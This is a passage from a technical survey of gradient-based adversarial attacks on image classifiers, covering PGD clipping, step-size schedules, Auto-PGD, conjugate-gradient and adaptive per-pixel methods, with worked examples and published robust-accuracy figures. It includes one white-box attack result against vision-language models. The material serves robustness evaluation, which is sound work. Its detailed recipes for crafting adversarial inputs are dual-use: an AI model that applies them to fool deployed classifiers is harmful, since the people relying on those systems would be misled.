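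If the loss keeps rising all the way to the bound, even a step that is far too large does no harm. For example, a sign step of 1, the width of the valid range, would move the grey pixel from 0.5 to 1.5 if its gradient is positive, and the nearly black one from 0.01 to −0.99 if its gradient is negative. With ε = 8/255, clipping returns them to 0.5314 and 0, the best values they can take.

Clipping changes only the coordinates that would leave the valid range. Scaling back the whole step would be far worse on an image. If the step would darken a single pixel that is already black, the only scale that keeps that pixel in range is zero, so thousands of other pixels would not change either.

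A recent measurement suggests that clipping rarely does much harm. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that only 3.18% to 3.41% of projected updates under an L-infinity limit failed to improve the attack's objective, and that discarding them changed the success rate by at most 0.38 percentage points. Some of those updates may have failed for reasons other than projection. The attack also ran for 500 iterations and used gradient magnitudes, so these results are weak evidence about a five-step attack that uses only gradient signs.

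### Clipping at every step or once at the end

PGD clips after every step, so it computes each gradient at a valid input. An attack can instead clip only the final result, but its later gradients then describe the model's behaviour on inputs that no one can submit, and the final clip may undo the misclassification.

A compromise comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. Their method keeps an unclipped perturbation δ in memory but computes the gradient at the clipped one:

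δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · ∇L(x + clip(δₜ), y).

Here clip limits each coordinate of δ to between −ε and ε, and the attack clips δ once more before returning it. The attack computes every gradient at an input within the perturbation limit, but δ keeps the magnitudes that ordinary clipping would erase. In the example with two coordinates, δ is (10, 1) after the first step. Adding the later gradient of (−2, −2) gives (8, −1), which clips to (1, −1). PGD with raw gradients would be at (−1, −1).

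Of the two points, (1, −1) is better if the early gradient of 10 in the first coordinate reflects a strong and lasting effect. If the loss has curved and the latest gradient is more reliable, the unclipped memory delays a necessary correction. Yang and colleagues argue for keeping the magnitudes because so many pixels reach the limit, 86.9% of them after seven PGD steps on their CIFAR-10 network.

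Keeping an unclipped δ is less useful with sign steps, because the steps contain no magnitudes to preserve. The unclipped δ records only how often the gradient pointed each way. Five upward steps of 3 levels take δ to 15, past a limit of 8, and the pixel moves back inside the limit only after three downward steps. With clipping at every step, the pixel moves inside the limit on the first downward step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also considers a change of variables, which makes clipping unnecessary.

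### Sparse, smooth and universal perturbations

The clearest failures of clipping date from 2018 and 2019 and come from attacks with unusual goals. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried to change as few pixels as possible, with the valid range as the only limit on the size of each change. They began with a version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and steps to it. The shortest such step in the L1 norm puts the whole change into the most influential coordinate.

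Against VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, this attack changed 0.037% of the pixels on average, about 19 in an image of 224 by 224, and fooled the network almost every time. Many of the new values were outside the range from 0 to 255, and the fooling rate fell to 13% after Modas and colleagues clipped the finished images. They describe the effect of a final clip as minor for dense L2 and L-infinity perturbations, since each pixel changes only a little and few leave the range. The effect of a sparse perturbation comes from only a few pixels, so clipping one of them can remove a large share of it.

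Moving the clip inside the loop did not improve the result. A probable reason is that the most influential coordinate stays the most influential after it has reached its bound, so the attack keeps choosing a pixel that can no longer move. SparseFool takes each coordinate off the list once it has used it. Suppose the attack needs a combined effect of 600 and has three pixels with influences of 3, 2 and 1 per brightness level:

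| Pixel | Influence per level | Change needed | Room available | Effect achieved | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Second | 2 | 150 | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| Third | 1 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |

Clipping a finished one-pixel solution would have achieved only half of the required effect. SparseFool still clips every pixel, but after each clip it recalculates how much of the effect is missing and uses the next pixel to make up the difference.

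Clipping can also distort the pattern of a perturbation. In *SmoothFool*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019) looked for perturbations that vary gradually across an image, partly because printers and cameras reproduce fine noise poorly. If such a perturbation brightens five neighbouring pixels by 20 levels but the middle one can rise by only 5, ordinary clipping gives 20, 20, 5, 20, 20, which introduces the kind of sudden change they wanted to avoid.

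SmoothClip, a replacement for clipping, marks the pixels that are out of range, blurs the marks so that they spread to neighbouring pixels, and subtracts a multiple of the result. It repeats this until every pixel is legal. With a blur that gives the middle pixel a weight of 0.5 and each neighbour 0.25, the five changes approach 20, 12.5, 5, 12.5, 20. The pattern stays smooth, but the two neighbours lose a total of 15 levels of legal movement.

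SmoothFool applies this correction in every iteration, so the attack can make up for the lost effect in later ones. With a mild blur, it fooled every network tested on more than 99.9% of images, using perturbations about 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's. A fixed perturbation limit would have made the lost effect harder to recover.

In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) built a universal perturbation, which is one pattern that fools a network on most images. They used no training images and instead maximised the activity the pattern caused in the network's layers. Each value of the pattern had to stay between −10 and 10 brightness levels. The pattern soon saturated, meaning that its values collected at these limits. Because the program clipped the pattern after every iteration, Mopuri and colleagues called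 the later updates "futile".

To counter saturation, one method halves the entire pattern, so that its values run from −5 to 5, and continues from there. An earlier version did this every 300 iterations, whether or not the pattern had saturated again. The newer version tracks the proportion of values at the limit and halves the pattern when that proportion rises by less than 0.00001 between iterations.

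Halving keeps the signs and relative sizes of the clipped values. A value whose gradient always points outward returns to 10, so halving doesn't help it. The benefit must come from values that change direction. A value at 10 that should be at −10 has to move only 15 levels after it is halved to 5, instead of 20. The network's gradients may also be different at the smaller pattern.

Mopuri and colleagues say that adaptive rescaling consistently helped, but their published results don't isolate its effect because their new method also changed the objective. Without any image data, the new method changed the predicted label on 84.88% of images for the network CaffeNet, up from 80.92% with the old one. For VGG-19, the rate fell from 43.62% to 40.68%.

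### When overshoot is costly

An L-infinity attack with a fixed sign step of size α does worst on coordinates whose best value lies inside their feasible interval. The error there can be as large as α, and more iterations don't reduce it.

Using fewer steps makes this worse because α has to be larger. The table below shows the largest possible error for different values of T, with ε = 8 levels and the common setting α = 2.5ε/T. The last column is calculated by squaring the error, again assuming a smooth peak.

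| Iterations (T) | Step size and largest error, in levels | Largest shortfall in loss, relative to T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 400 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 |

Overshoot therefore does the most harm when an attack combines a fixed step, sign updates and few iterations, on a model whose loss peaks inside the box. Changing any one of the three helps. A shrinking step closes in on the peak, a raw gradient step shortens as the gradient fades, and more iterations let the tester choose a smaller α and still cover the same distance.

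Even with plenty of iterations, a larger step can make an attack stronger. On the logit-pairing networks, overshooting helped the attack get past poor local maxima.

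## Shrinking the step over time

A fixed step size must be large enough to cross the feasible interval and small enough to settle on the best value. A schedule can use large steps early and small ones later.

The earlier pixel has a limit of 8 brightness levels and a peak at +7. With steps of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, its change goes to 4, 8, 6, 8 and then 7, so it reaches the peak in five steps. A constant step of 1 needed seven steps, and a constant step of 3 never reached it.

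Large early steps can also carry the attack past poor local maxima, as they did on the logit-pairing networks. Smaller steps can then bring it closer to a nearby maximum.

A schedule can also shrink the step too quickly. If the step drops from 4 levels to 0.4, a pixel may be almost 4 levels from its peak and need ten of the new steps to get back. The reach rule therefore applies again after every drop, so the remaining steps must add up to at least the old step size.

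### Schedules fixed in advance

The usual recipe in 2019 was a sign step with cross-entropy loss and a constant step size of about ε/10. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that this recipe was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. The recipe they start from instead uses the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It also uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate's step by its past gradients, and divides the step size by 10 twice during the attack. Because they changed the loss, the step rule and the schedule together, their remark doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

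Two attacks from 2020, GAMA-PGD and Margin Decomposition, start with a step of 2ε. GAMA-PGD comes from *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, and Margin Decomposition comes from *Imbalanced Gradients*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues.

| Attack | Step size over 100 iterations |
|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, with Adam | 0.1 until iteration 50, 0.01 until 75, then 0.001 |
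| GAMA-PGD | 2ε until iteration 60, 0.2ε until 85, then 0.02ε |
| GAMA-PGD on MNIST | ε until iteration 50, 0.1ε until 75, then 0.01ε |
| Margin Decomposition | from 2ε to almost 0 in 20 iterations, then from 2ε to 0 in the other 80 |

A sign step of 2ε is as wide as the widest possible feasible interval, so it moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its interval. GAMA-PGD uses this step size for its first 60 iterations, so it moves almost entirely between corners of the allowed box during that time. It also starts at a corner, because its random noise is either −ε or +ε for each pixel. The later drops in step size leave enough room for correction, because the last 15 or so steps can together cover about 0.3ε and the steps before them leave an error of at most 0.2ε.

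Sriramanan and colleagues chose different settings for MNIST because the loss surface of robust MNIST networks is more complex. The smaller first step also suits MNIST's many black pixels, because a step of ε is enough to cross a black pixel's feasible interval.

Margin Decomposition uses a smooth curve instead of sudden drops. In the second stage, the step size at iteration k is

α = ε · (1 + cos(π(k − 20)/80)).

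This gives 2ε at iteration 20, ε at iteration 60 and 0.29ε at iteration 80. At iteration 100 it gives exactly zero, so the last gradient has no effect. There are two stages because the attack changes its loss. The first stage uses only one half of the margin loss, either raising the highest wrong-class score or lowering the correct-class score, and the second uses the whole loss. The jump back to 2ε moves nearly every pixel to an end of its interval, so the first stage affects the second mainly through the gradient signs at the point where it stopped.

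### How much a schedule adds

Both 2020 attacks also changed the loss, so their success can't be credited to the schedule alone. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) reports results that come close to isolating the schedule's effect. It compares three step-size rules for one attack, which switches between three losses, on 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks. Each run had 100 iterations and no restarts.

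| Step-size rule | Average robust accuracy over 15 networks |
|---|---|
| constant ε/4 | 55.76% |
| GAMA-PGD's schedule | 55.63% |
| cosine schedule, restarted for each loss | 55.61% |

Both schedules beat the constant step on all 15 networks, but only by 0.13 and 0.15 percentage points on average, or about 13 and 15 of the 10,000 test images. The choice of loss mattered more. With the step fixed at ε/4, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway through the attack lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the better of the two losses alone.

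The comparison covers attacks with plenty of iterations and a sensible constant step. Switching to a schedule would have helped far more if the constant step had been ε/100.

### Auto-PGD, line by line

A fixed schedule shrinks the step at the same iteration for every image. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, first checks whether the large steps are still working. Its procedure for an L-infinity limit has five parts, and an L1 limit needs a separate version.

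1. Set the step size α to 2ε and take one ordinary projected sign step from the starting point.
2. At each later iteration, compute an ordinary step and blend it with the previous move:
   z = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))
   xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))
3. If the new point has the highest loss so far, save it.
4. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, test two conditions. Condition 1 holds if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Condition 2 holds if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then.
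5. If either condition holds, halve α and return to the best point found so far.

The momentum in part 2 shortens the large first steps. When the gradient of a pixel resting at +8 levels turns downward, a plain step of 2ε would move the pixel to −8. With momentum, it moves only 0.75 of the way, to −4. Auto-PGD therefore reaches points inside the box even while its step size is 2ε.

Returning to the best point found so far suits a smaller step, because small steps search only the area around their starting point. The area around the best point is more promising than the area where the last large step landed.

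The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iteration budget. Each gap after that is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The last one has no effect, because the published algorithm tests it after the final gradient step.

Here is an invented run with a limit of 8 levels, so the first step size is 16.

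| Checkpoint | Step size before it | Steps that raised the loss | Needed to avoid condition 1 | Best loss so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16 | 12 of 22 | 17 | 1.9 | halve (condition 1) |
| 41 | 8 | 15 of 19 | 15 | 2.4 | keep |
| 57 | 8 | 12 of 16 | 12 | 2.4 | halve (condition 2) |
| 70 | 4 | 11 of 13 | 10 | 2.7 | keep |
| 80 | 4 | 5 of 10 | 8 | 2.8 | halve (condition 1) |
| 87 | 2 | 6 of 7 | 6 | 2.9 | keep |
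| 93 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 5 | 3.0 | halve (condition 1) |

The row for checkpoint 57 shows why the method needs condition 2. An attack that repeatedly climbs for three steps and falls back on the fourth raises the loss exactly 75% of the time, so condition 1 would never halve the step and the cycle would continue. Condition 2 halves it because the best loss has not improved. This condition cannot trigger at the checkpoint right after a halving, so each new step size has time to improve the best loss.

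This run ends with steps of one level. If the step had halved at every checkpoint, the last steps would have been ε/64, or an eighth of a level.

Auto-PGD's checkpoints scale with the planned number of iterations. The first halving can come after six iterations in a 25-iteration run, while in a 1,000-iteration run the step stays at 2ε for at least 220. A tester who plans 1,000 iterations and stops at 100 has therefore run only the exploration phase, which is a weaker attack than a planned run of 100.

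### The 2020 comparison

Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with constant step sizes on four robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. The loss levelled off early at most of these sizes. At very small sizes it kept rising but ended no higher. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every run length tested, from 25 to 1,000 iterations. Its loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

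They then attacked 43 networks with 100 iterations and five restarts. They ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did at least as well as the best of these six settings on 32 networks. This was a demanding test for Auto-PGD, since finding the best PGD setting for each network requires running all six.

The best single setting was ε/4 with momentum. The table gives average robust accuracy over all 43 networks. The difference-of-logits ratio is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

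| Loss | PGD, ε/4 with momentum | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD matched or beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Here too, changing the loss made more difference than changing the step size. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the PGD average by more than four points, and replacing the constant step with Auto-PGD lowered it by less than one point.

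The advantage appears even smaller on the 15 networks that Antoniou and colleagues tested, most of which are newer. Robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was on average 0.23 points lower than under a constant step of ε/4 without momentum when both attacks used cross-entropy, and 0.49 points lower when both used the difference-of-logits ratio. Their own attack, which uses a constant step but three losses, was stronger than Auto-PGD with either loss on all 15 networks.

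### Where a constant step of 2ε did better

With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did worse than the best PGD setting on 11 networks, but by less than 0.1 percentage points on five of them. The other six show a clear pattern and are listed here with PGD run without momentum.

| Network | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
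| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.80% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 60.61% | 54.96% | 57.19% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% | 26.93% |
| An MNIST defence from 2019 | 20.27% | 20.23% | 23.83% | 0.00% |

Croce and Hein suspect that these defences mask their gradients, meaning that the gradients are misleading or close to zero even though adversarial examples exist. They compare PGD with a step size of 2ε to an "informed random search". Each iteration jumps to a new corner of the box, and trying many distant corners works better than following the gradient gradually when the gradient is unreliable.

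Auto-PGD begins with the same step size but probably reduces it too soon. Random jumps lower the loss about as often as they raise it, so condition 1 holds and the attack halves the step size that was finding adversarial examples. Auto-PGD's momentum also keeps it away from some of the corners.

The last column shows results from AutoAttack, which also uses other losses and search methods. It found that the true robust accuracy was at least 17 points below the best result from any step size in the table. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap in several of the defences. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two gradients, one for the best wrong class and one for the correct class, and if one is much larger, it alone determines the direction. They suspected that label smoothing, in which the training labels give some probability to wrong classes, causes this imbalance,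 and tested the idea by adding label smoothing to two ordinary training methods.

| Training | PGD, constant ε/10 | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Normal with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appeared to make the adversarially trained network about six points more robust under PGD, but under Margin Decomposition the network was slightly less robust with smoothing than without it. A constant step of 2ε that beats a schedule is therefore a warning about the model, and the next thing for a tester to change is the loss.

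### Auto-PGD in current use

Auto-PGD accounts for two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard still uses. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes standard AutoAttack as the common test for deterministic CIFAR classifiers.

Habibi and colleagues' own network does vary in its output between runs, because its internal state starts from random values. They tested it with AutoAttack-rand, a version for such models that averages the gradient over 20 random passes, and measured 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Auto-PGD's rules are less reliable on a random network because the loss can rise or fall by chance. A checkpoint may count chance rises as progress, and the point saved as "best" may have a high loss only because of a single random draw. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100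 steps, as well as attacks that use no gradients from the network, which gives some protection against this kind of failure.

### Conjugate gradients with the same step-size rule

The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack, from *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, keeps Auto-PGD's starting step, checkpoints and halving conditions but changes the direction of each step. If gₖ is the current gradient, the direction is

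sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁, with βₖ = −(gₖ · yₖ)/(sₖ₋₁ · yₖ) and yₖ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ.

The attack then moves each pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of sₖ. The weight βₖ depends on the latest change in the gradient, whereas Auto-PGD always gives the previous move a weight of 0.25.

Suppose the last gradient and direction were both (2, 1) and the new gradient is (−0.5, 1.5). Then yₖ is (2.5, −0.5), βₖ is about 0.44 and the new direction is about (0.39, 1.94). An ordinary sign step would now decrease the first pixel's value, but this attack keeps increasing it.

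When this attack returns to its best point, it also restores the direction it had there and the point that came just before it. Its first run starts from the middle of each feasible interval instead of the original image, so a black pixel starts at ε/2 and can move equally far up or down.

With the margin loss and equal budgets, it succeeded more often than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust networks. On about three quarters of them, a single run of 100 iterations did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD. Each iteration took nearly the same amount of computation in both attacks. The gains were small in absolute terms, at most 1.01 percentage points on the 17 CIFAR-100 networks. Both attacks use the same step-size rule, so most of the gain must come from the step direction, though the starting point may have helped.

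Textbook conjugate gradient methods choose each step size by line search, which tries a step, measures the objective and adjusts the step until the result is good enough. The attack avoids this because every trial requires another pass through the network. Auto-PGD's rule needs no extra passes because it uses losses the attack has already computed.

### Line search and a reason to stop

The attacks so far can stop at the first misclassification, but if an image stays correctly classified, they run until their iterations are used up, whether or not the loss is still improving. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this makes the results unreliable. They gave Auto-PGD 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images, and recorded the iteration at which it found its best loss. That iteration varied widely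 between images and often came after AutoAttack's default limit of 100, so they conclude that the default mostly stops the attack too early.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Auto-PGD cannot shrink its step before iteration 110 of a planned 500, so its best points naturally come late. A fairer test would compare the final losses of complete runs with 100 and 500 iterations. The longer runs in Croce and Hein's experiments ended with a higher loss, which supports the conclusion but doesn't show how many more images the model would have misclassified.

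Liang and colleagues instead use PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained optimisation. It chooses a direction from past gradients, finds the step size by line search, and stops when two measures fall below a tolerance such as 0.01. One is how far the point violates the limits, and the other estimates how close it is to a stationary point, where no small allowed move improves the loss to first order. The loss may still be higher elsewhere, so the solver also runs briefly from ten random starts and continues from the best.

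The valid range alone imposes 6,144 bounds on a CIFAR-10 image, and handling them separately would slow the solver badly. Liang and colleagues combine them into one constraint, which requires the square root of the sum of squared violations to be zero. With a tolerance of 0.01, a single pixel can still be as much as 2.55 brightness levels outside the range, so the image still needs a final clip.

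A PGD program could use the stopping test without the solver. Under an L-infinity limit, the difference between x and clip(x + ∇L) is zero exactly when x is a stationary point. The attack already computes the gradient, so the check adds almost no computation.

The solver took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD. The table shows robust accuracy for each combination of method and loss. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

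| Test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | Solver, cross-entropy | Solver, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 limit 4.7 | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity limit 0.016 | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% |

The solver roughly matched Auto-PGD with the margin loss but largely failed with cross-entropy under an L-infinity limit, where it left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 88.71%, compared with 90.81% on clean images. Adding all the solver's adversarial examples to those from Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 percentage points. This suggests that Auto-PGD was not stopping far too early on these networks, because a slower method with a proper stopping rule should then have found more adversarial examples.

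## A separate step size for each coordinate

A schedule changes the step size over time but applies the same one to every pixel. An attack can also adjust it pixel by pixel, and in one sense the sign step already does. Long, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, write the sign of a gradient g as

sign(g) = g / √(g²).

The denominator normalises the gradient, so one value of α works for gradients of any size. But because the denominator contains only the current gradient, a pixel whose gradient has just fallen from 7 to 0.01 still moves as far as before.

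AdaGrad puts the pixel's whole history in the denominator. If gₜ is the pixel's gradient at step t, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + (α/√t) · gₜ/√vₜ ), where vₜ = (g₁² + … + gₜ²)/t.

The factors of √t cancel, so the pixel moves by αgₜ divided by the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far. RMSProp, a later optimiser, instead uses a running average, vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ², in which older gradients count for less. With β = 0 and a constant step size, this is the sign step. Adam keeps the running average in the denominator and replaces gₜ in the numerator with a running average of the gradients.

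### A steady gradient and an alternating one

Suppose α is 3 brightness levels, one pixel's gradient is always +1, and another's alternates between +1 and −1. The table shows how far each pixel moves at each step, ignoring bounds. Adam's numerator is a running average of the gradients that gives the previous average a weight of 0.5, with the usual correction for starting from zero.

| Step | Sign, steady | Sign, alternating | AdaGrad, steady | AdaGrad, alternating | Adam, steady | Adam, alternating |
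|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | +3 | −3 | +2.12 | −2.12 | +3 | −1 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +3 | +1.29 |
| 4 | +3 | −3 | +1.50 | −1.50 | +3 | −1 |
| 5 | +3 | +3 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +3 | +1.06 |

AdaGrad gives the two pixels the same step size because squaring the gradients removes their signs. When gradients keep the same size, AdaGrad only shrinks the step as 1/√t. In Adam, opposite gradients cancel in the numerator, so the alternating pixel moves less. With the more common weight of 0.9, its moves settle at about α/19.

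Because AdaGrad's steps shrink, the reach rule also requires a larger α. Ten steps with a steady gradient cover about 5α instead of 10α, so α must be at least 0.4ε to cross a feasible interval of width 2ε. With 100 steps, 0.11ε is enough.

### Less cycling near a bound

AdaGrad's denominator is more useful when a gradient changes size. For example, the earlier pixel, with a limit of 8 levels and a peak at +7, could have a gradient of 7 − z, where z is the change so far.

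| Step | Sign, α = 3 | Sign, α = 8 | AdaGrad, α = 3 | AdaGrad, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.49 | 6.87 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 5.38 | 7.02 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5.95 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 6.92 | 7.00 |

With α = 8, both methods move the pixel to the bound in one step. The gradient there is −1, so the sign step then moves the pixel back by the full 8 levels. AdaGrad's denominator still includes the first gradient of 7, so AdaGrad moves the pixel back by only 1.1 levels and the cycle dies out.

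The same memory can slow an attack. If changes elsewhere in the image leave this pixel with a gradient of −0.1, AdaGrad moves it by only about 0.014α per step. In RMSProp the large gradient's weight decays, but with β = 0.999 it takes about 700 steps to halve, which is longer than most attacks run. Gradients that arrive while a pixel is saturated do less damage here than in momentum. The denominator ignores their sign, so they shorten the pixel's later steps but don't hold it at the bound.

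### Clipping under a different scale for each pixel

Convergence proofs for these methods use a distance that weights each coordinate differently. After a step to a point u, the nearest allowed point z minimises the sum of hᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)², where hᵢ is a positive weight such as √vᵢ. In a box, each coordinate's term can be minimised separately, and a positive weight doesn't change where the term is smallest, so z is still the ordinary clip of u.

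This fails when coordinates share a limit on their total change. Suppose the changes to two coordinates may add up to at most 1, and a step has made each change equal to 1. With equal weights, the nearest allowed point is (0.5, 0.5), but with weights of 1 and 9 it is (0.1, 0.9). It also fails if the scaling mixes coordinates instead of stretching each one separately.

### A problem that sign steps cannot solve

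Karimireddy and co-authors found in a 2019 paper, which Long and colleagues cite, that sign methods can fail even on convex problems. Convex problems are the easy case for minimisation, because every local minimum is as low as any other. An attack maximises the loss, so its easy case is a concave loss, which has no poor local maxima.

A sign step can fail even on a concave loss with two pixels. Let the loss be −|a − b| − ½|a + b|, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. The peak is at a = b = 0. At a = 1 and b = 4, the gradient is (0.5, −1.5). A sign step of 1 leads to (2, 3), and another leads to (3, 2). There the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so the next step returns to (2, 3). Every step raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount, so a + b stays at 5. Shrinking the step brings a and b to 2.5 each, but no closer to the peak than that.

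AdaGrad preserves some of the difference between 1.5 and 0.5. From the same start with α = 1, its first two steps also leave the sum at 5, but after four steps the sum is about 4.05.

### AdaI-FGM and AdaMI-FGM

In 2023 Tao and colleagues applied the AdaGrad update to the basic iterative method and called the result AdaI-FGM. They tested it mainly by transfer, which means making adversarial examples on one network and counting how often another misclassifies them. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, a limit of 16 brightness levels and ten steps. The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception-v3.

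| Attack | Denominator | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | current gradient, per pixel | 21.2% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| AdaI-FGM, version 1 | average of past squares, per pixel | 45.7% | 42.9% | 34.2% |
| AdaI-FGM, version 2 | running average of squares, per pixel | 43.1% | 42.1% | 34.3% |
| AdaI-FGM, version 3 | average of past L1 norms, shared by all pixels | 42.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

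Version 3 has no separate step sizes, yet it keeps 84% of version 1's average gain, so most of the improvement must come from something else. Longer steps are a likely cause. The basic iterative method took steps of ε/T, or 1.6 levels. For the new attacks, Tao and colleagues tried seven values of α and chose 1/16 for version 1. This is about 16 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about eight if they run from −1 to 1.

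AdaMI-FGM adds 0.07 times the last actual move to each step. Compared with the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, it succeeded more often in six of 12 transfers to normally trained networks and in none of 12 to adversarially trained ones. Its loss on the source network converged faster, which matters more to a tester with full access. But nearly every attack in the study fooled its source network on almost every image, so the success rates there can't show which attack is stronger.

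### AdaMSI-FGM

Long and colleagues' own attack, AdaMSI-FGM, also adapts the weight of the last move:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · gₜ/√vₜ + bₜ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ), where bₜ = sₜ₋₁/(sₜ + 1) and sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖gₜ‖₁.

Here vₜ is AdaGrad's average of squares, λ is 0.6, and ‖gₜ‖₁ is the L1 norm of the whole image's gradient. In the experiments the limit was 4 levels, α was a constant 0.1 level and T was 10. Without the last term, a pixel with a steady gradient would move by one level in total. If the L1 norm is always 10, bₜ starts at 1.11 and falls to 0.56, and the pixel moves by 3.9 levels. If the norm is always 1, the pixel moves by 1.3 levels. Multiplying the loss by a constant therefore changes how far this attack can move a pixel, which is not true of a sign step.

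On eight normally trained ImageNet networks, examples from AdaMSI-FGM transferred more often than those from PGD or AutoAttack, by 2 to 17.8 percentage points. PGD was at a disadvantage because its ten steps of ε/10 cannot cross a full feasible interval from a random start. In a second test, AdaMSI-FGM did better than Dong and colleagues' attack in all 12 transfers to adversarially trained networks. Its success rate on the four source networks was slightly lower than theirs every time, however (96.5% against 99.3% on ResNet-101, for example), so it would be a somewhat weaker attack for measuring robust accuracy.

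### The momentum-based matrix of 2025

In December 2025 Tao and colleagues proposed AdaMI, which divides the momentum by its own history instead of the gradient's:

mₜ = μₜmₜ₋₁ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁
vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)mₜ²
xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + (α/√t) · mₜ/√vₜ ).

They call the list of vₜ values, one per pixel, a momentum-based adaptive matrix. When β = 0, the ratio mₜ/√vₜ is the sign of the momentum, which Dong and colleagues' attack uses.

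This choice undoes part of what Adam does for the alternating pixel. If the decay factor μ is constant and below 1, that pixel's momentum settles at a small magnitude and changes sign at every step. Its root mean square is equally small, so the ratio of the two returns to ±1, and only the factor of 1/√t still shrinks the swings.

The measured transfer gains are mostly small, and Tao and colleagues call them marginal in certain cases. With examples made on ResNet-34 at ε = 8/255, the success rate rose from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception-v3 and from 47.2% to 51.5% on DenseNet-121. The perturbations also seem to have become easier to see, because the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of altered images differs statistically from the originals, rose from 30.3 to 34.6.

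A white-box test on two older models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, is more relevant to robustness testing because no attack came close to complete success. Accuracy was 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points lower under AdaMI than under PGD. For PrismVLM without extra text from the image, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.1% under PGD and to 21.5% under AdaMI. Tuning may explain some of the difference, because Tao and colleagues generally chose β by grid search but left rival attacks at their standard settings.

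### What the regret bound proves

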